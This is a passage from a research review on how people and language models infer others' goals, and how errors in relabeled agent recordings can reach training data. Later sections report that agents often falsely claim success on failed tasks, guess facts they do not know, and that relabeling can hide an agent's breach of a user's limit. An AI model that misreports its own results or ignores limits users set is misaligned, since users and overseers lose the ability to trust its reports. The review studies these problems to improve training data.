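The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most animations the latest movement pointed to the likely goal. Its largest errors came from the mazes with a gap, where people used the earlier part of the path, which the rule couldn't use. The third experiment separated the models more clearly. When the alien detoured through the same spot from several starting points, people concluded that it wanted to visit that spot, and only the model that allowed stops predicted this.

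No single model was best in all three experiments, and the researchers adjusted each model to fit the ratings. The best value of β was 0.5 for judgments made looking back and 5 for predicting routes. The results are good evidence that people consider the alternatives an actor passed up, but they don't establish one formula for how they do it.

### Candies and electric shocks

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested the same idea on choices between a few options. They gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing somebody's choice between bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained candy X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For about half of the students, the items were electric shocks instead, and they judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

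Choosing X alone over four other single candies is strong evidence of liking X, but choosing a bag of four candies that includes X over a bag with one candy is weak evidence, because almost anyone would take the larger bag. The researchers' model gives each item a value, adds up the values in each bag and assumes that people are more likely to choose bags with higher totals. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much the person values X. The researchers tried two ways of ranking the cards with this model, and two simplified versions that used only part of Bayes' rule.

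| Basis for ranking the cards | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the person's favorite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Only how likely the choice would be if X were the favorite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| Only how surprising the choice is | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The third row does badly because it leaves out other explanations. Someone offered only one bag will take it whether X is their favorite or they hate X. The students evidently allowed for this.

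Individual students differed in ways the averages don't show. The researchers also tried to predict each student's rankings from simple features of the cards, such as the number of items in the chosen option. In the shock group, a single feature predicted the rankings of 21 of the 39 students better than the full model did, although the researchers had fitted the feature's weight to each student and hadn't fitted the full model. For candies, matching the model took at least four features for most students, and for 13 of 41 even ten weren't enough. Many people may therefore use shortcuts when every option is unpleasant. Jern and colleagues point out that people also treat gains and losses differently in their own choices.

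### When the people observed aren't rational

These correlations measure how closely people's judgments agree with a model, not how accurate those judgments are. Accuracy couldn't be measured, because the circles had no goals and the people choosing candy were hypothetical. An observer who assumes that others choose well will be wrong about anyone who doesn't, even if the rest of the observer's reasoning is perfect.

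Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman list several ways people fall short of near-optimal choice: they have false beliefs, plan badly, and make choices at one time that conflict with their choices at another. Suppose that half of the smokers in an office want to quit. An observer assumes that someone who wants to quit would buy cigarettes on only 5% of mornings, while someone content to smoke would buy them on 90%. After seeing a colleague buy a pack, the observer puts the probability that the colleague wants to quit at 5%. If people who want to quit in fact give in on 70% of mornings, the correct probability is 44%.

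Watching for longer makes this overconfidence worse. After three mornings of purchases, the observer's estimate drops to about 0.02%, while the correct figure, treating the mornings as independent, is 32%.

Jern and colleagues found that people do allow for some imperfection in others. In another of their experiments, 30 participants treated a choice made several times as stronger evidence of a preference than the same choice made once. If they had expected everyone to choose perfectly, repetition would have added no evidence, since a perfect chooser would always repeat the choice. Repetition is informative when mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. But a habit or a lasting false belief can produce the same mistake every time, and then repetition misleads the observer.

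Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their close fit is surprising, given how irrational people can be. They suggest that people may be nearly optimal at finding their way around simple spaces, so observers are right to expect efficient routes there. Or people may have an idealized picture of other minds, as they do of physics. The first explanation gives no reason to expect similar efficiency when someone is choosing a pension or using unfamiliar software.

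### Character and circumstance

The best-known error in explaining behavior is to attribute it to a person's character or beliefs when the situation would explain it just as well. Psychologists call this correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), 51 American students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly from another student's political science exam. Some were told that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the exam had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

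| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam dictated the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the exam dictated which side a writer argued, that side is weak evidence of what the writer believed. Yet knowing that the side was assigned only halved the difference. Participants made some allowance for the circumstances, but too little.

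Only ten people read a pro-Castro essay that the exam had required, and their estimates varied far more than those in any other group. Some apparently took the essay at face value while others disregarded it. Jones and Harris worried that some participants had overlooked or doubted the exam instructions, so they ran a second experiment in which the essay was an opening statement for a debate, where speakers often argue for positions they don't hold. Participants in that experiment showed the same tendency.

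Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a page of course notes, reports that researchers have replicated the effect for over 30 years and on topics other than Castro. Culture seems to affect how easily people correct for it. Choi and Nisbett (1998) found that both Korean and American students showed the effect, but it shrank more among the Koreans when the experiment made the writer's lack of choice obvious.

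Part of the effect may come from the method, because participants who have to mark a number on a scale have no good way to answer "I can't tell". Part of it may also be reasonable. Suppose 10% of students support Castro, all of them would write a competent defense of him if told to, and only half of the others would manage it. A competent defense then raises the probability that the writer supports Castro from 10% to 18%, even though the writer didn't choose the side. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) make a similar but more general argument in *The "fundamental attribution error" is rational in an uncertain world*. An observer rarely knows exactly how strong the pressure was, and if some people could have resisted it, going along is weak evidence of agreement.

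This reasoning also explains why Jones and Harris's participants concluded that a writer who produced a balanced essay opposed the side they had been assigned. A shift as large as the one in the table is harder to explain this way, since the essays were mediocre and nearly any student could have written one.

### Judging by the result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to evaluate decisions whose results depended on chance. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision as better when they read that the patient survived than when they read that he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Students who were asked whether the outcome should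 count said that it shouldn't. Aiyer and colleagues replicated the effect in a larger, preregistered study in 2023.

An outcome can be legitimate evidence of someone's skill when the observer doesn't know how skilled they are. If 10% of surgeons are careless, and careless surgeons lose 20% of their patients while careful ones lose 8%, then a death raises the probability that the surgeon was careless from 10% to 22%. But the students in this experiment had all the relevant information the physician had, and they were rating the decision to operate, which was just as sensible if the patient died.

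Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. People who hadn't been told the outcome gave the British about a 34% chance of winning. Those who were told that the British had won gave them 57%. Groups who were told that the war had ended differently also gave a higher probability to the outcome they had read about. The effect remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Chen and colleagues repeated that version with 890 people in 2021 and found the same effect.

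Later events can be good evidence of what someone wanted earlier. Baker and colleagues' participants rightly used the later steps of an alien's path in this way when they looked back at it. The error is to forget how uncertain things looked at the time. Someone who searches three pages of a website before finding a refund form may seem, in hindsight, to have been looking for the form all along, when they actually wanted to exchange the item and gave up. Annotators could guard against this error by writing down the likely goals before they see how a recording ends, then comparing these with their final answer.

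### Harmful side effects

Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003) describes a company chairman who approves a new program knowing that it will harm the environment. The chairman doesn't care about the harm and only wants to make a profit. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said that the chairman helped the environment intentionally. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, found the same asymmetry across dozens of groups of participants.

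The chairman has the same goal in both stories, so an observer who treats the harm as his aim has misread his intent. But the participants may not have made this mistake. They judged whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, and in ordinary English people can do something intentionally without having it as their goal, as when someone knowingly wakes the neighbors by starting a motorcycle. Knobe took the results as evidence about what "intentionally" means, not as a failure of reasoning.

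Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) offer another defense, similar to the reasoning about candy. They argue that the asymmetry comes from a sensible use of social norms as evidence. Most people avoid harming the environment if they can, so someone who goes ahead with a program that harms it reveals something unusual about their priorities. Going ahead with a profitable program that also helps the environment reveals almost nothing, since nearly everyone would do it.

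The finding still matters for anyone who uses people's descriptions as labels. If a user deletes a shared folder to free up space and a colleague loses work, an annotator may say the user deleted the colleague's files on purpose. That could fairly describe what the user knowingly did but be wrong about what the user wanted.

### Recognizing mistakes and failed plans

People immediately understand how someone gets locked out of their own house, but an observer who assumed that everyone is perfectly rational would not. Even 18-month-old children will offer help to an adult whose plan has just failed.

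*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that accounts for this. When researchers apply noisy rationality to a series of actions, they usually assume that the actor has worked out the best route to the goal and occasionally slips while following it. In this model, the actor instead searches a limited number of possibilities, carries out the resulting partial plan, and then plans again. The actor can therefore reach a dead end even if it follows each partial plan exactly. The observer considers many combinations of goals and partial plans, and gives more weight to those that predict the observed actions.

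One test of the model used a puzzle in which an agent tries to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so using a key too early can put a gem permanently out of reach. Eight people watched ten attempts, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new model's and at 0.51 with those of a standard noisily rational model. The new model also ranked the correct goal first in 79% of attempts by real people at this puzzle and in 73% at a word-building task, after seeing three quarters of each attempt. Only five people supplied those attempts, but they planned however they liked, which suggests that the model's assumptions about planning were roughly right.

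Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two more kinds of mistake in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The actor may carry out a wrong action, such as dropping a block, or may temporarily confuse the goal with something similar. In one attempt at the gem puzzle, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors that lead to the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the agent opened the first door, the 18 participants included in the analysis recognized that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would fail. At that moment, the noisily rational model lowered the probability of the red gem and favored the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach.

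In the word-building task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. One agent stacked "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People identified "pear" at once, while the noisily rational model favored "reap" because it is fewer moves away from "paer". Overall, the full model's correlations with people's judgments were 0.87 and 0.86 in the two tasks. Its advantage depended on the type of mistake, and models that allowed only for slips did slightly better when the agent just took a few false steps in the gem puzzle.

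People were better at inferring an agent's goal despite its mistakes than at describing those mistakes. Participants were asked afterward whether the agent had made a mistake, and they always answered correctly when it hadn't. When it had, 81% noticed in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word task. They correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that observers can infer the right goal without consciously recognizing a mistake.

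Participants in both tasks had a great deal of help because they knew that the agent wanted one of three gems or one of five words. They could not conclude, for example, that the agent wanted to get stuck at the second door. The annotators who misread the truck booking in the screen recordings had to come up with the possible goals themselves.

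## What systematic errors do models make when they infer goals?

Language models tend to treat people as more rational than they are, and they describe people's motives more kindly than humans do. They may also explain the same result differently depending on whose name is attached to it. Hindsight bias looks weak in the newest models tested, while outcome bias varies widely between models. Most of these tests cover judgments about motives, preferences or blame, not the instructions that relabelers write, so they can't show how often such errors reach training data.

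### An overly rational picture of people

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on two tasks, predicting people's choices from their options and inferring people's preferences from their choices. For the first task, they used 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had already made. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of winning $12 or nothing has an expected value of $6. Someone who maximized expected value would always take that gamble over a sure $5, but many people prefer the $5.

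Five models reasoned step by step and then predicted what a person would choose.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with maximizing expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's predictions correlated much more strongly with the rational rule (0.94) than with people's actual choices (0.48). Part of this gap comes from the format, since a single answer can agree perfectly with a rule that picks one gamble, but a group of people usually splits. However, the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers asked for the share of people who would choose each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

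Step-by-step reasoning made the predictions more rational but not always more accurate. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with expected value, and its answers sometimes ignored the probabilities. Reasoning raised the model's correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised its average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The same happened with both Llama models, probably because the answers became all-or-nothing.

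To test the other direction, Liu and colleagues gave the models the 47 candy and shock choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment. The models compared the choices two at a time because GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank all 47 at once. GPT-4o's ranking of how strongly each choice suggested that someone liked candy X correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. For shocks, its ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model's (0.74), so GPT-4o may share some of people's shortcuts too.

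GPT-4o therefore agrees with people about what a choice reveals, but both assume that people choose more rationally than they do. Suppose a traveler pays $30 extra to make a $300 ticket refundable. Someone who maximized expected value would do this only if they thought there was at least a 10% chance of canceling, so a relabeler might write "book a flight for a trip I may have to cancel". But many travelers simply dislike the thought of losing $300. A human annotator who makes the same assumption as the relabeler would approve the label.

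### Tests of newer models

Newer models seem even closer to the rational ideal, although most of the tests examine the models' own choices and not their predictions about people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering were consistently more rational. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a standard model of risky choice to gambles chosen by people and by language models. The fitted β was 0.49 for people and 1,000 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini Pro model. The 1,000 is probably the highest value that the fitting procedure allowed, but it means these models almost always picked the option that the fitted formula valued more.

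*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that GPT-5's judgments of games matched game theory better than those of the earlier o3, but matched people's judgments worse. It was also harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice. This could matter for recordings of beginners, such as the Photoshop and Excel users in GUIDE, because a relabeler that expects competent behavior may label a mistake as intentional.

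None of these studies repeats the candy experiment on a current model. If a relabeler assumes too much rationality, its β is too high, and it will infer too much from a single choice, as the observer at café B did by using β = 1 when the walker's choices were much noisier than that.

### Kinder motives than people see

Models also differ from people in which motives they infer. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either stays silent or tells the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Two groups totaling 867 people had rated the physician's character and four possible motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or embarrass the colleague.

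Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the physician's character much as people did but rated the physician's motives more favorably. On a six-point scale, they rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm 1.07 points lower. One of the human groups rated a physician who reported the fraud no higher on concern for others than one who stayed silent, but every model rated the physician who reported it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

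Current models show a similar pattern. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the physician reported the fraud, all four models rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. The physician is fictional, so there is no true motive to compare these ratings with. The models could be wrong, or people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers.

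### Reading motives inside a model

A low rating for malice has two possible explanations. The model may not register a hostile motive, or it may register one and leave it out of the answer. Wu and Shi tried to tell these apart in Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, by using linear probes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

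score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for texts with some property and low for texts without it. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations carry information about the property in a simple form, though the model may not use that information.

The researchers wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, changing only the sentence that gave the person's motive. They trained one probe per motive on these texts, then applied each probe just before Gemma rated the physician. They scaled both the probe's reading and Gemma's rating so that 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The opposite of concern for others was self-interest, and the opposite of duty was the wish to harm.

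| Motive | Told the clinic: probe | Told the clinic: rating | Told the authorities: probe | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, Gemma's ratings and the probe readings were close to zero and didn't differ reliably, so there was no sign of a hostile interpretation that the ratings left out. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the probe readings. Gemma rated duty higher in this story than in texts that stated it outright.

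A low probe reading means little if the probe can't detect the motive, so the researchers tested it by adding a sentence saying that the physician wanted to harm the colleague. The reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. They also pushed Gemma's activations toward the average for texts about harm. At the right strength, this brought the ratings of hostile and selfish motives to the human level, but it also raised the already exaggerated rating of concern for others.

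The difference between Gemma and people was larger in free-text answers. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee in a similar story acted as he did. Depending on what the employee did, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a hostile motive, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%, while adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length left it at 7% or less. Gemma can evidently infer malice when the text supplies a reason for it. Nobody asked people about the version with the grudge, so it isn't clear whether Gemma mentions malice too often in that case.

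The probe results have several limits. A probe measures only one direction in the activations, so Gemma could represent malice in a form the probe misses. The position of zero depends on which motive counts as the opposite of malice, although the main results held under two other choices. The researchers wrote the training texts with help from a language model. The method requires access to a model's activations, so they couldn't check whether Claude's ratings arise in the same way. All the stories also concern whistleblowers, whom models may judge more kindly than other people.

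If the pattern is general, it would affect recordings that fit a harmless motive and a harmful one equally well. An employee who copies a client list to a personal drive a week before resigning may be backing up their contacts or taking the clients to a competitor. A relabeler with Gemma's tendencies would probably write down the harmless motive unless something in the recording pointed to the harmful one.

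### Whose success and whose failure

The explanation a model gives can also depend on who the person is. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three open models short statements such as "Wei, a Chinese, won a national math competition". The models had to explain each success or failure by effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, or luck. The researchers changed the name and the stated group while keeping the event the same, and calculated

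d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability the model gives to that explanation. A positive score means that the model mainly credits or blames the person, and a negative one that it mainly points to circumstances. For a relabeler, this could affect the inferred goal as well, since someone who failed for lack of effort may not have wanted to succeed.

Scores varied with gender, race, religion and nationality, but not in one consistent direction. The models often attributed failure to the person if they were Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean. They credited or blamed Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women more than men from the same groups. They mostly attributed outcomes for white and Black men to circumstances. All three models attributed failure to the person more when two people appeared together than when one appeared alone. Qwen-32B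 was the only model that gave East Asian people in these pairs less personal credit for success.

Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalized groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but these results are less clear-cut. For people who appeared alone, the significance tests compared each group's score with zero, not with another group's score. The statements also contain too little information to establish which explanation is correct. But changing only a person's name shouldn't change how a model explains an event, so any real difference between groups is a bias even when the correct explanation is unknown.

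Age can mislead models as well. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, most of them released this year, misjudged which of several answers a teenager had written. In 603 sessions, the researchers then told the model which answer was the teenager's and asked it to explain its reasoning. The explanations mentioned stereotypes in 119 of those sessions, 68 of them with DeepSeek V4. These explanations aren't good evidence of what caused the mistakes, because the models wrote them after learning the truth.

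### Character and circumstance

Jones and Harris found that people give too little weight to circumstances when they explain behavior, which is called the fundamental attribution error. There is little evidence that models share this error. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used invented management decisions to test 20 models for 30 biases. On their scale, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum, GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error and 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier.

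In some tasks, models make the opposite error. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, asked Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma whether disaster-related tweets were asking for help or offering it. One tweet during a wildfire addressed "anyone with horses that need shelter" and gave a link. Llama 3 classified it as a request for help, apparently because it contained the words "need shelter". When asked to write down the user's goal first, Llama 3 concluded that the user wanted to connect horse owners with a shelter, and it classified the tweet correctly. This step improved results more generally, much as GPT-5.5 planned better after writing down the preference it had inferred.

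A model's role can also affect how it explains failures. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar split between language model agents assigned to carry out a task and those assigned to review it. A judge model is a reviewer, so it may blame the agent for a failure that a broken website caused.

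### Hindsight and luck

Older models showed clear hindsight bias. It averaged 0.33 across the 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested and was one of the stronger biases in their study. Current models do better in at least one test. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described 90 everyday situations and asked models how likely each of two possible results was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the models which result had occurred, but asked them to ignore this and estimate that result's probability from the situation alone.

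People in such experiments usually give higher estimates once they know the result. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were told the result and instructed to set it aside, their estimates fell slightly. The models may have overcorrected, or they may have seen the situations before, since these come from a public dataset. Without the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 points higher, which would still put them at most about two points above its estimates before it learned the result.

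Models may still show hindsight bias when they judge people. In a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues, which repeated an experiment on legal responsibility, models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Relabelers also see how each recording ends, so they could mistake what the person achieved for what the person originally wanted.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests outcome bias more directly, using agents that write lessons from past attempts and read them before the next one. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could choose between two tools, and a log showed how reliable each had been over at least 180 runs. For example, a tool might have worked in 204 of 240 runs, or 85%. One more failure would lower that to 84.6%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time.

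A model read about an attempt in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool. Across 11 current models, fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson and the failure was still in their context. The written lesson therefore affected the choice much more than the failure alone.

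Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure might be a sign of a fault when the log didn't say whether failures were independent. The effect was 18 percentage points in that condition and 4 points when the log said that failures were independent. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. The effect stayed below 10 points in all five Claude and GPT models, while the other six models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed a clear effect, as large as 35 points in one case.

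Prompting the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral prompt that allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. A relabeler's prompt could likewise let the model answer that the recording doesn't reveal the person's goal.

### Would a judge model catch these errors?

AgentHER's judges check only whether a recording satisfies its label, and such a check can't catch most of these errors. For example, a report to the authorities satisfies both "protect the patients" and "get my colleague into trouble". To catch a mislabeled motive, a judge has to make its own inference about the person without repeating the relabeler's mistake.

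A judge filters out far fewer wrong labels when it shares the relabeler's mistakes. Suppose a relabeler gets the intent wrong in 20 of 100 recordings, and a judge accepts every correct label and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. Four of the 84 accepted labels are then wrong, or about 5%. Now suppose the judge makes the same mistake as the relabeler in ten of the 20 wrong cases and accepts those labels, but still rejects 80% of the other ten. Twelve of the 92 accepted labels are then wrong, or 13%. The two models would also agree more often, so the data would look more reliable.

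Using a judge from another family should help with some biases more than others. Outcome bias varied so much between models that a Claude or GPT judge might well reject a lesson that Gemini or Grok drew from bad luck. But Nakayashiki tested only whether models followed their own lessons, so this is a guess. The kinder view of motives appeared in all ten models that Wu and Shi compared with people, from five developers, so a judge from another family would probably share it. It may also share the assumption that people are rational, which was stronger in more capable models. Malberg and colleagues also found that related models often had similar biases, as did four of the largest models they tested.

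A larger judge or a more detailed prompt may reduce the errors. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), 45 models gave answers consistent with a known bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. The rate was up to 39.5% lower in larger models and up to 14.9% lower with more specific prompts.

Even strong models often disagree with experts when they judge people. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong et al., 2026) asked 32 models to rate, on a four-level scale, how much responsibility and blame characters in short stories deserved. The study kept only the questions on which two psychologists agreed. The best model, Grok 4.3, matched their answer 58% of the time. A failure to notice intentions probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In some smaller models, linear probes detected with nearly 90% accuracy whether a character had acted deliberately, and strengthening that signal made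 the models assign more blame, as human judges would.

The most useful test would give a relabeler and a judge the same recordings with known goals, such as those Berkovitch and colleagues used, and count how often both infer the same wrong goal. Agreement alone wouldn't show that they were right, since the human annotators in that study agreed with each other more often than they identified the true goal.

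## What goes wrong when models are trained on inferred intents?

A model can learn bad habits even from inferred instructions that describe the behavior correctly. It may learn to state facts it doesn't know, to report success regardless of the outcome, or to ignore limits that users set. Researchers have measured the first effect in controlled experiments, though not on back-translated data. The evidence for the others is mostly indirect.

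### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a backward model reads a web page about a village bakery and writes the instruction "Write a short history of a village bakery". The page gives the founder's name and the year the bakery opened, but the instruction contains neither. Training a model on this pair rewards it for producing details it had no way to know, and it may then make up details about other bakeries. Cohen and colleagues' small model learned to invent parts of users' goals for a similar reason.

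*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) trained models on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to the model. The models learned the new facts slowly, and as they did, their tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 new ones. They also tested the model on other facts it knew before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. It didn't fall when the training data contained only familiar facts.

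The model might have been picking up a general habit of guessing, or the new facts might have been interfering with similar old ones. To find out which, Kaplan and colleagues taught it the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. A general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so interference was probably the main cause.

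While that experiment measured what a model forgets, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) looked at what a model does when asked about things it may never have known. The paper used 3,468 pairs from Open Assistant, which also supplied Humpback's seed pairs. It tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base knew a claim in a response by asking the model five questions about the claim, twice each. The model knew roughly 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge, so about a fifth of the factual claims these answers taught were new to it.

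They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, changing only which claims stayed in the responses. They also trained each version on the same 302 examples of refusing to answer. The table shows what happened when they asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Factual claims in training that the model already knew | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
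|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Unfamiliar claims nearly eliminated refusals, even though all three versions were trained on the same number of refusals. This looks much more like a habit of guessing than the results on forgotten facts do, though guessing and forgetting may well occur together. Going from half unfamiliar claims to all unfamiliar claims changed little, so the harm didn't grow steadily here. The responses also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last.

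One remedy is to remove claims outside the model's knowledge from the responses. When Becker and colleagues used another model to do this, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 36% to 56%. But the number of correct claims fell by half, and the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies. It also refused 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy, which has a smaller downside, is to penalize the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. With the penalty, the model lost 2 points on familiar facts instead of 15, and it still learned the new ones. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4. The problem was mild there even without the penalty, since ordinary training left the model only 2.6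 points less accurate than it was before.

Back-translation can also put the facts in the instruction, as HSS-Synth's detailed instructions partly do. If the request gives the bakery's founding date, the model can copy it instead of guessing. Rewriting the response may also help a little. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, rewriting shortened web pages by about 6%, possibly by removing irrelevant information. But a shorter page can still contain facts the model doesn't know.

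### Data without failures

Most of AgentHER's WebArena demonstrations began as failures, but all of them count as successes in the training data. Such data gives a model few examples where the right response is to refuse, say that a task is impossible, or admit failure.

Training data made this way also rarely includes requests that require a clarifying question. A relabeler writes the instruction after seeing the result, so the instruction can include every detail the agent needed, as in "book a table for four at seven on Friday". A real user may write only "book us a table", and a good assistant would ask for the missing details.

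Some methods remove impossible tasks on purpose. When *GUI-ReWalk* (2025) finds that a generated goal can't be achieved, a model rewrites it into an achievable one. In one example, a search for a file in a local app became a web search, which succeeded. The recording is useful because it shows an agent recovering from a dead end, but the agent never tells the user that the file isn't there.

Current agents struggle in these situations. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announce when they have finished. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, 75.8% of their failures included a false claim of success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) classified 3,037 failures by nine agents. The agents that read pages as text usually failed by stopping before the task was done. In *MEGA-GUI* (2025), existing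 models recognized at most 38.9% of 54 impossible screen instructions, while a system designed to detect them recognized 78%.

These studies tested finished agents and didn't compare ways of training them, so they don't show that relabeling is to blame. A direct test would train the same model with and without relabeled failures, then give both versions impossible tasks.

Developers can add the missing cases. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to produce impossible tasks in bulk. Several agents attempt a task with a fixed set of tools, and the researchers then remove the tools that every successful attempt used. The correct response is then to say that the task can't be done. Some of these tasks may still be possible by a route that no agent tried.

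Failed attempts could also supply such examples. The agent that searched seven suppliers and found none below the price cap had almost everything it needed to answer the original request well. A developer could keep that request and replace only the final message with "None of the seven suppliers is under your limit, and the closest is $12 over." Adding refusals may not be enough, though, if the rest of the data still trains the model to give answers it can't support. The version of Becker and colleagues' model trained on data in which half the claims were unfamiliar refused only 13 biographies, even though its training data included 302 refusals.

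### Broken constraints that become successes

If a relabeler turns the supplier attempt into "compare the prices of these suppliers", the new pair is correct because the new request has no limit. But the training data no longer shows that the agent was told to respect a limit and exceeded it.

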